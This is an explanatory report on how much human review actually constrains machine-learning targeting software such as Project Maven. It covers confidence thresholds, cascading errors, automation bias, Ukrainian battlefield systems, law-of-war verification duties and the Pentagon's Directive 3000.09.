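# Human review and autonomy in military machine-learning targeting systems before large language models

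## What machine-learning targeting systems do and where people check them

A machine-learning targeting system is software that helps armed forces find objects and people to attack. Its developers collect examples and use a training procedure to fit a statistical model to them, instead of writing rules for recognising a tank or a militant. From about 2012 to 2023, armed forces and intelligence agencies built many such systems, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, and Lavender, an Israeli database that ranks people as suspected militants.

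Officials usually say that in these systems the software proposes and a person decides. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said of his forces' AI tools that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, reports the remark in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) and warns that what a system can do and how people are to use it are separate matters. A person who can say no may change a great deal or hardly anything, depending on what the software shows them, what else they know and how long they have to look.

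### Three tasks

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. The same is true of human review, because targeting software does at least three jobs and each gives the reviewer something different to check.

An object detection model receives a frame of drone video or a satellite image and returns boxes with labels such as "truck" or "building". A reviewer can look at the same image and disagree with the model's output.

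Some software scores people by combining records about them, such as phone calls, message data, social-media links or changes of address, into a number that ranks each person by resemblance to known members of an armed group. None of these records shows membership directly. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who interviewed experts on such tools for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of phone traffic in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The records show how many calls passed between two handsets, but to read that number as a tie within an organisation, an analyst has to assume that many calls mean such a tie and that each phone has only one user. A reviewer who doubts the score therefore needs separate evidence about the person, which may take days to find or may not exist.

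The third job is recommending which weapon to use on which target. The software takes a list of targets and a list of available weapons and calculates the pairing with the best chance of success. Much of this is conventional optimisation rather than machine learning, and the result depends on values that people enter. An analyst may enter the wrong number of targets or give one of them the wrong priority. A planning tool that its makers set to favour speed will still favour speed when civilians are present. The reviewer has no image to compare with the output, so they have to check the inputs.

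### From an image to a score

Suppose a drone films a flatbed truck with a long tubular load, parked beside a warehouse. The software that examines the frame contains a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. To build it, people labelled thousands of images as "rocket launcher" or as something else. A training program then repeatedly adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs came close to the labels.

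When a new frame arrives, the classifier passes the pixel values through many layers of weights and ends with a single total for "launcher", here called z. A last step squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the truck, z is 1.9 and the confidence score is 0.87. A confidence score is the number that a model attaches to its output.

A score of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if the developers have checked that about 87 in every 100 objects with such a score were launchers, and then only for pictures like the ones they checked. Holland Michel's ICRC report describes the score as a measure of how well something matches previously observed patterns, and as an imperfect guide to whether the label is correct in a particular case. If the training images included few drilling rigs, a truck full of drill pipe can easily score 0.87. Even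 subtle differences in how a force collects its images can cause errors.

Machine-learning systems are harder to review than older rule-based software because nobody wrote their rules, so a reviewer cannot look them up. The ICRC report adds that these systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. This is too strong for a classifier with fixed weights, which will normally return the same score for the same image.

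A score does nothing until someone decides which scores to act on. The threshold is the cut-off above which the software shows an output or acts on it. Two kinds of mistake follow from it. A false positive is something wrongly flagged, such as a pipe lorry marked as a launcher. A false negative is something wrongly missed, such as a launcher that scores too low to appear. Say the drone films 1,000 vehicles in a day and 40 of them are launchers:

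| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Flags for the analyst to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 24 | 16 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 9 | 29 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 36 | 4 | 84 | 120 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 finds 12 more launchers but adds 78 wrong flags. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed launchers and wrong flags; the force needs a better model or better images to do that. The lower threshold also gives the analyst four times as many flags to review, and seven in ten of them are wrong, compared with one in five at 0.90. The truck, which scored 0.87, reaches the analyst's screen under two of these settings, but nobody looks at it under the strictest one.

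Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a choice that people reviewing individual cases cannot make. Anonymous Israeli officers have said that their military lowered a threshold in the first weeks of the 2023 Gaza war. Holland Michel foresees tools that would adjust the threshold automatically based on the time of day or how close friendly troops are.

### One truck through the targeting cycle

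Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, which runs from finding and identifying a target, through approving and carrying out the strike, to assessing the damage. United States joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO's version is much the same. Staffs move back and forth between the phases.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives, in this case to stop rocket fire on a town. People can already intervene before the truck appears, because they choose what the software searches for, in which area and above what threshold, say 0.75. The second phase is target development. The drone films the truck, the classifier returns 0.87, and the truck becomes a candidate target, meaning that a system or an analyst has put it forward but nobody has yet approved it for attack. An image analyst can accept, correct or reject the label. If the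 analyst accepts it, colleagues can check other sources to see whether radar traced any rockets to this street and who uses the warehouse, and they can still keep the truck off the target list.

The third phase is capabilities analysis. Software pairs the truck with a missile and estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby. A planner can pick a smaller weapon, or notice that the map used for the estimate omits the clinic next door. In the fourth phase, the commander approves the attack and assigns an aircraft, refuses the attack, or asks for another hour of observation. During the fifth, execution, the crew sees the truck again and can call off the strike if men start unloading pipes. In the sixth, analysts study images of the wreck. Their check comes too late to prevent this strike, but it can help the force discover the mistake and correct the training data or the threshold. If they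 record only that the missile hit what the crew aimed at, the files will list a truck carrying pipes as a destroyed launcher.

In the truck example, somebody could intervene at seven points, six of them before the explosion. A staff may plan a deliberate attack like this over weeks. When the target may drive away, the same steps have to fit into minutes, and one person may handle several of them. Holland Michel cites estimates that machine assistance could shorten some search and recognition work from hours to minutes, and other work from minutes to seconds.

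### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the person who approves

All the software in this example is decision support, which means it proposes, ranks or summarises for a person who decides, and does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is the most common wording, and it comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which quotes the directive, also notes that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum.

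The two kinds of system can contain the same classifier. If engineers installed this one in a munition that circles overhead and dives on anything the classifier scores above 0.75, the munition would hit the truck without anyone checking the target first.

Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing proceeds until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it, as when an air-defence battery fires at incoming missiles unless its operator vetoes it. *Warfare* (2026), which uses this classification, treats the difference between on-the-loop and fully autonomous systems as one of degree, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Decision support formally keeps a human in the loop. The truck example shows why that is not enough, even though it looks like the safest arrangement.

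Suppose the load is actually drill pipe. The file that reaches the commander contains a labelled image, a suitable missile and a low estimate of civilian harm. Everyone after the image analyst has checked their own part assuming the label was right, so the error carries through every later step. This is usually called a cascading error. The commander can refuse, but the file contains no reason to. If nobody re-examines the image, the analyst's click determined the outcome, though arguably the earlier choice of 0.75 over 0.90 had already done so.

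Software that merges several steps leaves people even less to check. The ICRC's preface to the report contrasts a plain output, which classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, with a richer one, which gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The richer output combines an identification, a judgment about danger and a choice of weapon under a single number. Holland Michel argues that with a sufficiently complex system, the human decision shrinks to a yes-or-no judgment about whether to trust the system. People also tend to judge the same facts differently when the wording differs, and Wood and colleagues think these framing effects may dispose people to accept a recommendation even when the whole decision remains theirs. For example, a score of 0.87 could appear as "Threat, 87%" in red letters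 or as "possible launcher, check the load".

Specialists disagree about how much of this to blame on the software. The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that such systems augment human decisions without influencing them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat an operator's passivity mainly as human error, except where standing procedures tell people to follow recommendations uncritically. They differ more about responsibility than about cause and effect, and both positions allow that human review can work. An analyst with the full video, a few minutes and no penalty for rejecting labels would probably have seen the pipes. The software may also catch what people miss. For example, a better map would have shown the planner the clinic.

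### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. An analyst commits the first kind by accepting the label "launcher" when the pipes are in plain view, and the second by never scanning the rest of the frame and so missing a real launcher that the system did not box.

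Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when that output is more reliable than one's own judgment. It can cause deaths as easily as automation bias can. Holland Michel describes an operator who, because earlier warnings were false alarms, ignores a correct warning that civilians may be near the target.

Both definitions depend on how reliable the machine is, so an approval rate alone cannot prove either failing. An analyst who accepts 95 out of 100 flags is relying on the machine far too much if 40 of them are wrong. If only five are wrong and the analyst rejected those five, the check is working perfectly.

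### Older models inside newer systems

"Before large language models" refers here to a type of model more than to a date. Large language models, which power chatbots, learn from very large bodies of text and answer typed requests in prose. The models in the truck's story return a box, a label, a rank or a number. These older models stayed in use underneath when chatbots were added to targeting software. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that came out of Project Maven, as a combination of computer vision, machine learning and data integration. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), lists functions of Maven's tools that cover most of the truck's journey: spotting and classifying objects, matching weapons, estimating collateral damage and assessing the strike afterwards. Wood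 and colleagues describe a similar build in MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, with vision models that detect and track objects and a box on top for plain-English questions. If a classifier mislabels an object today, the error can therefore reach an officer in a chatbot's fluent prose.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a person's check changes the result, meaning whether the outcome would have been different without the reviewer. Programme documents describe what designers intended the reviewer to do. Accuracy tests give some idea of how many wrong outputs reach the reviewer. Experiments come closest to measuring the check's effect because they can compare people's decisions before and after they see the machine's advice, but they usually involve volunteers and no risk to life. Insiders have described what reviewers did under wartime pressure. Accident inquiries reconstruct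 single cases in detail, while casualty records cover many strikes but seldom show who looked at what.

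## How Project Maven was built around human review

American forces fighting Islamic State in 2017 filmed far more drone video than their analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day and that a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Much of the job consisted of counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Most of the footage disappeared without anyone looking at it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, did not expect hiring to solve this. According to *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (Trajectory Magazine, 2017), adding 1,000 analysts was not feasible.

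The baseline for Maven's review step is low, so software that scans all the video and shows an analyst a small part of it can increase human attention overall, even if the analyst watches each feed less closely than before.

### The founding memo

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the new team to "augment or automate" the work of turning raw drone video into reports and passing them on. He asked first for computer vision software to detect and classify objects in the video and raise alerts. The team was to add these algorithms to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints and update him every month. A steering group of senior officials and lawyers oversaw the project.

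The memo includes no step where a person checks the system's output. Work may have thought this unnecessary because the alerts would go to people whose job was already to look at the video. But he gave two different instructions, to augment the analyst and to automate the analyst's task.

Maven's founders also chose a problem in which mistakes would do little harm. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Allen thought drone video met these conditions as long as the software only counted cars, but he warned that analysts could use the same footage to judge whether a person was taking part in hostilities and was therefore a legitimate target.

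Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, had that second use in mind early on. He was an intelligence officer who wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI straight to the people running operations, as Katrina Manson tells Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, interviewed Cukor every Friday for a year for her book on Maven. The check that Maven inherited from video analysis therefore came to be used before decisions about strikes, although nobody had originally designed it for that purpose.

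### From labelled footage to live drones

The pipeline begins with people labelling old footage. In 2017, the Department of Defense reported Cukor as saying that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. According to Allen, people individually labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Labellers work with no operation under way and nobody waiting for an answer. Their labels go directly into the training data, so they influence the model more than any later reviewer does. Allen does not describe a second person checking the labels. The list of classes matters just as much, because a detector with no class for drilling rigs will either ignore a rig or label it as the class it most resembles.

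Developers then trained the detectors on computing clusters they had to build themselves. They gave unfinished versions to analysts familiar with drone video from the campaign, whose reactions quickly showed them when their approach was wrong. At this stage, analysts' corrections reached the model indirectly, through developers who decided what to change in response to complaints and made the changes in later versions.

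In early December 2017, the first algorithms reached analysts supporting real missions against Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, dates the introduction in Iraq and Syria to the same month and adds the Baledogle airbase in Somalia as a third location. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

Nobody checks the detector frame by frame while it runs on a live feed and marks the objects that pass its threshold. An analyst watching the same video can still notice an unmarked truck, but the project was meant to spare analysts that kind of watching. Allen expected them to move on to higher-value work. Staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, are well aware of an old objection to this hope. *Human-On-The-Loop*, by Arthur, Ayers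 and colleagues, opens with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 remark that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts. Analysts may learn what an ordinary street looks like from the air by doing dull work such as counting cars.

The clearest case of field experience changing the models came early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the US European Command and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps set up a targeting cell to help the Ukrainians. In her interview with Bateman, Manson says that the algorithms were poor at first because nobody had adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff collected more satellite imagery, called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, and had the models retrained overnight using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

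This was fast, and it shows that feedback from users to the model can work under wartime pressure. But it depended on the error being obvious. Officers who know that a column of tanks is on the road will notice when the software fails to find it. If a detector mislabels one lorry in fifty, nobody can report the error until somebody checks the lorries.

### What the analyst sees and validates

The Maven team demonstrated the idea behind the display with a film scene in which James Bond rides a motorbike through a market while software labels objects on the screen "motorbike," "vehicle" and "basket." In today's platform, the labels appear over satellite or drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes potential targets appearing inside a yellow box on the user's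 screen.

According to CSIS, analysts are then responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that Maven's models generate. They can do this in the interface, which shows a box and a label over the video.

CSIS does not say whether the analyst sees a confidence score, how long an analyst normally spends on a box, or whether a rejected label goes back into the training data, all of which matter for judging this step. The 2017 practice of collecting users' feedback suggests that some corrections do go back, but collecting feedback about a product is different from recording every rejection and training on it.

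The Pentagon split the project in 2022, which may have made this harder. NGA produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed its text-based functions. A correction made on the screen would then have had to pass from one organisation to the other before it could change a model.

Validating yellow boxes does not catch objects the software missed, since a missed launcher has no box. Manson says that the software began to detect people whom human screeners had not seen in the video. If this is right, it is a real gain, but it makes some labels harder to check. An analyst who cannot make out the figure inside a box cannot confirm the label by looking again, and has to find other evidence or accept the label without confirmation.

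The volume of imagery also limits human review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of imagery from its satellites. At that scale, people have to let software choose what they look at, so in practice a reviewer checks the model's selection and has little idea of what it left out.

CSIS goes further and says that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgment. Its figures support the claim about speed but do not measure judgment. Gregory Allen, who praised the project in 2017, co-wrote the explainer, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. That makes CSIS a good source on the platform's functions but a weaker one on how well people use them.

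### Google, Palantir and the single map

Google was an early supplier. When its involvement became public in March 2018, the company said that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for non-offensive uses. The first claim fairly described the software that analysts had received three months earlier. Employees still protested against the company's part in military AI. CSIS writes that Google withdrew, while Manson writes that it chose not to renew its contract and so did not quite drop out.

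Cukor had already planned something larger, and his own team argued about it. According to Bateman and Manson, he wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google was supposed to build this map, a sort of Google Earth for war. After Google left, Cukor called Palantir, a data-integration firm whose platform he believed in, and pitched the idea that became Maven Smart System. "Human review" would still have accurately described what happened to images under his plan, but "non-offensive" is much harder to reconcile with a map designed for targeting.

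The map brings together drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before it existed, analysts consulted separate systems, some through paper printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Combining these sources is the best argument that Maven improved review, because an analyst who doubts a label can check what radar or signals intelligence shows at the same spot without leaving the screen or phoning another office. That check could have saved the truck in the drill pipe example.

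The same map can also hide uncertainty, because a dot shows only a conclusion, and an officer has to choose to go back to the image behind it. Palantir's documents describe a live, synchronised view that all users share. If that is accurate, a label that one analyst wrongly confirms reaches everyone at once. A correction can presumably spread just as quickly once someone makes it.

The system has grown a great deal. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers about 80,000 users in 2026, but this is an extrapolation rather than a count, based on a claim by Palantir, the supplier, that its user base has doubled every six months for over two years. Manson told Hendrix that every American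 combatant command had the platform by April 2026. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

Maven's first reviewers were specialists in drone video. A platform with tens of thousands of users has many who have never analyzed drone video and who see the labels only after someone else has reviewed them.

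### From a yellow box to an order

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and the software lists aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. A recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on video from the same screen.

At this stage, a planner or commander checks a ranked list of options. CSIS says the interface also shows information about friendly forces and civilians. The demonstrations do not show whether the ranking takes civilians into account or leaves that to the user. This matters a great deal, because someone who trusts the order of the list may assume the software has already considered civilians. CSIS also does not describe any way in which choosing the third option over the first would change the ranking next time.

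Officials emphasise approval more than any other step, as American commanders did in June 2026 (Schogol, 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). In the demonstrations, "the user" performs every step, including approval, from picking the box to sending the aircraft. Real units divide these jobs among several people with different authority. Still, the software allows fewer people to do more of them.

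Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, considers putting this work on one screen a breakthrough. He said in March 2026 that staff used to do it in eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. Copying coordinates this way is slow and leads to mistakes, but each transfer also put the target in front of someone new, who might ask what it was. Using one screen removes both the copying errors and these unplanned checks, so a force that wants a second person to look at the target now has to assign someone to do it.

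### Intelligence that "no human hands" touch

NGA has deliberately removed one human check from at least some of its products. The earliest account is Freedberg (2025), a June report for Breaking Defense on a talk by the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. NGA was already putting a standard template around every AI-generated intelligence product, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). "No human hands actually participate in that particular template and that particular dissemination," Whitworth said. Hvylya's *From Seabed to Space*, which summarises a later article by Manson in *WIRED*, describes the products as intelligence reports for American decision-makers.

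The analyst no longer checks the product before it leaves the agency. The first person to look at a label is whoever receives the product, perhaps a commander with other duties and less training in reading satellite images. Wrong labels are also less likely to be corrected and fed back to the model, because the analyst, who is best able to spot them, never sees them.

Other checks remain, because people still train the models, and a report about a truck still has to go through target development and the commander's approval before anyone can order the truck destroyed. Whitworth wanted the label so that commanders, the defense secretary and the president would know that no person had worked on what they were reading. That is more honest than sending out unreviewed output in the usual format. But the label may not make readers more careful, since a busy staff that sees it on every product may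 stop noticing it.

The volume of such output could grow quickly. Whitworth has said that Maven "significantly" increased its number of models after NGA took it over, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*.

### Ukraine's systems

Ukrainian forces built a similar shared battlefield map, Delta, but added image recognition late. Delta collects reports from drones, satellites and soldiers. Kropyva runs on tablets and helps artillery crews plot positions and calculate their fire. GIS Arta matches reported targets with guns that can reach them. These systems are mainly conventional software. Delta combines reports, and the artillery tools apply ballistics and matching rules that people wrote. Machine learning is used chiefly in video-analysis tools connected to Delta, which detect vehicles much as Maven's models do.

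With Kropyva or GIS Arta, a drone operator or observer has usually identified the target before the software is involved. The software then helps with arithmetic and allocation, where an error is more likely to send the shell to the wrong place than to select the wrong target. In Maven, the software flags possible targets first and a person checks them afterwards. As Ukraine adds automatic detection to Delta, part of its practice moves towards this order. *What is the kill chain*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, attributes the country's heavy investment in AI for collecting and processing data to the need to complete the whole sequence faster, from finding a target to assessing the damage.

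The two countries' systems also met in the 2022 targeting cell. American staff passed the Ukrainians "points of information", a term chosen to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. Formally, the Ukrainians decided whether to strike. Manson says that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon. In those cases the Ukrainian officer could hardly repeat the American analyst's check, and officially the analyst had not been reviewing a target.

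### An invented strike, stage by stage

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report by critics of these systems, divides a fictional attack into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published it in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

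In the story, algorithms flag a disused community centre, and an army tracks every phone that enters it. Software translates a message from one phone as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another system gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, and the army classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing force. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The evidence includes social-media posts, phone calls to enemy personnel and camera records of trips near a base. The analyst runs out of time, skips part of the file and confirms the score. A commander quickly sends a drone, more software identifies crates and men of military age, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

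People take part in surveillance, identification and selection here, and could stop the process at several points, but each works with material that other software has already translated, filtered or scored. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop exists only on paper"), an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026), quotes Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend giving this as her main objection to the phrase "human in the loop". An operator may be present and still be unable to check the output. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, puts more weight on behaviour. She told Democracy Now! that people under the pressure of war simply approve what the software recommends, which makes the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice.

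The two objections call for different remedies. More time and better training might help an analyst who accepts too much, but one who cannot read the dialect would still need a translator.

Antipov also repeats a figure that he says the report takes from a recent book on American military AI. In some operations, people were directly involved in only two of six stages, a third stage had partial human oversight, and the rest ran automatically. His headline is that AI already controls four of the six stages of a strike, which omits "some operations" and counts the partly supervised stage as automatic. The count also depends on how a strike is divided into stages. Airwars starts with sensor data and makes selection a separate stage, while the Ukrainian ministry's six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An operation could automate collection, tracking and damage assessment and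 still leave a person to identify the target and approve the attack. The count doesn't show how much the two human stages mattered or whether people did more in them than click quickly.

Airwars chose fiction because armed forces keep their real platforms secret and outsiders cannot reconstruct an operation in detail. The writers therefore chose the story's three-minute limit, and the story can show how a check might fail but not how often checks fail. An official demonstration likewise shows that an analyst can reject a yellow box, but not how many boxes real analysts reject, how long they look first, or whether they are right.

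## What military rules require of the human reviewer

The law of war places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. It has no rule about checking a machine's output. The fullest written version of these duties is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Britain has ratified the protocol, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts the core duties as binding on its forces.

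### Who carries which duty

| Duty | Who carries it | In the case of the truck with the tubular load |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects | Everyone who takes part in the attack | Establish whether it is a launcher or a civilian lorry |
| Verification: do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Look at the image again, check radar, find out who uses the warehouse |
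| Precautions: choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Pick a smaller missile or wait until the street is empty |
| Proportionality: hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage | Those who plan or decide, in practice mainly the approving commander | Weigh the clinic next door against stopping the rockets |
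| Cancellation: stop if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive | Anyone able to stop the attack, including the aircrew | Break off when men start unloading drill pipe |

Clearly, a commander who approves a strike "decides" and an officer who chooses the weapon "plans". The image analyst who accepts the label is a harder case, because the analyst supplies a fact that others use in planning. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties reach. When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it declared that they bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew this reservation years later.

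Commanders are allowed to rely on what their subordinates report. Military lawyers judge a decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so a commander who receives a labelled image with no sign of doubt about the label might not break any rule by destroying a truck that turns out to be carrying drill pipe. The analyst has the best chance of noticing the pipe, even though the commander has the clearest duty to verify the target.

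What a reviewer must do depends largely on the word "feasible", which most states read as practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. An aircrew under fire can do less than a staff with a week to plan. Better software can also make the duty more demanding. If Maven's map lets an analyst check radar data for the same street in ten seconds, the analyst can hardly argue that the check was impracticable.

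The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to include a similar presumption, which holds unless the available information indicates a military target. Neither text gives a percentage, so a commander cannot learn from them whether an 87 per cent chance that an object is a launcher is enough to justify an attack. A software threshold of 0.75 set by an engineer is not a legal standard of proof either, although busy reviewers may come to treat it as one.

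### American doctrine from nomination to approval

In the United States, a joint publication on targeting and instructions from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how staff carry out these duties. For a deliberate attack, they start with target development. Analysts open a file on the truck and record what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what a strike would achieve. They also add the classifier's label and any information from radar, intercepted signals or informants.

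Vetting checks the accuracy of that intelligence. Specialists, sometimes from agencies outside the command, recheck the identification and the location. This is the best stage for catching a wrong label, because people are still asking whether the truck is a launcher. At validation, the staff asks whether striking a launcher at this location would serve the commander's objectives, and whether the law and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) permit it. Validation relies on the identification already in the file, so a staff can validate the target correctly and still destroy a truck that was carrying drill pipe.

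Planners then estimate collateral damage by working through five questions:

1. Have we positively identified the object?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians do we expect to kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive, or high enough that a more senior commander must decide?

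The answers depend on weapons data and on assumptions about how many people occupy a given kind of building at a given hour. The method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in a car that turns into the street, so a low estimate doesn't mean the street is empty.

A military lawyer reviews the file and advises the commander, who decides. The lawyer may notice that the file omits the clinic or that the strike needs approval from higher up, but usually knows no more than the commander about what the truck is carrying.

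For a target that may drive away, staffs use a faster process called dynamic targeting, in which vetting may consist of one analyst looking at the video once more. American rules of engagement have commonly required "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful. In 2013 President Obama tightened the standard to "near certainty" for drone strikes outside active war zones, but neither standard is defined as a numerical probability.

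These stages protect civilians only if the people in them look at different evidence. Suppose an analyst confirms the launcher label with a second intelligence report that came from the same detection model. If the model was wrong, the target file now lists two sources for the same mistake. NGA's "machine-generated" template could prevent this if staff copy the "machine-generated" label into the target file.

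### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon policy adds rules for weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, says the new version revises it without radically changing it. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition drops "human", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

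The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The research service adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore meet the standard by choosing where and when to use a circling munition, without seeing the target it hits.

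The directive is more specific about what operators need. They must have an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgment.

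Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three must then verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment, which is the closest thing in the directive to a test of human review.

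Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, and neither do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Little is known about how the review works in practice. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

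### Does a person's approval put software outside the directive?

Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are those whose targets a person selects, so human selection does not by itself exempt decision-support software. The Department of Defense lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets among the functions of these weapons, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A detection model on an armed drone fits this description well. The drone does not need the senior review, but it still needs realistic testing, an understandable interface and trained operators.

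A separate clause does exclude much targeting software, because it says the directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven Smart System runs on office screens and carries no missile, so the clause probably exempts it. This is somewhat open to argument, because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes both the weapon and the related equipment it needs. If an officer can pick a target and order the strike from one screen, a lawyer could reasonably claim that the software is part of that equipment. The directive has no rule for deciding when software becomes part of a weapon.

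The directive's testing and interface rules therefore apply to a classifier on an armed drone but probably not to the same classifier on a headquarters screen, even if the same analyst checks it in the same three minutes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes removing this difference by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update of the existing definitions.

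Even where the directive clearly applies, the word "select" is hard to apply. Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. If a model identifies a truck and an analyst clicks "confirm" two seconds later, the model arguably selected the target. The directive requires the operator to retain control over the decision but does not specify how much time or information that takes, so on a formal reading any click would satisfy it.

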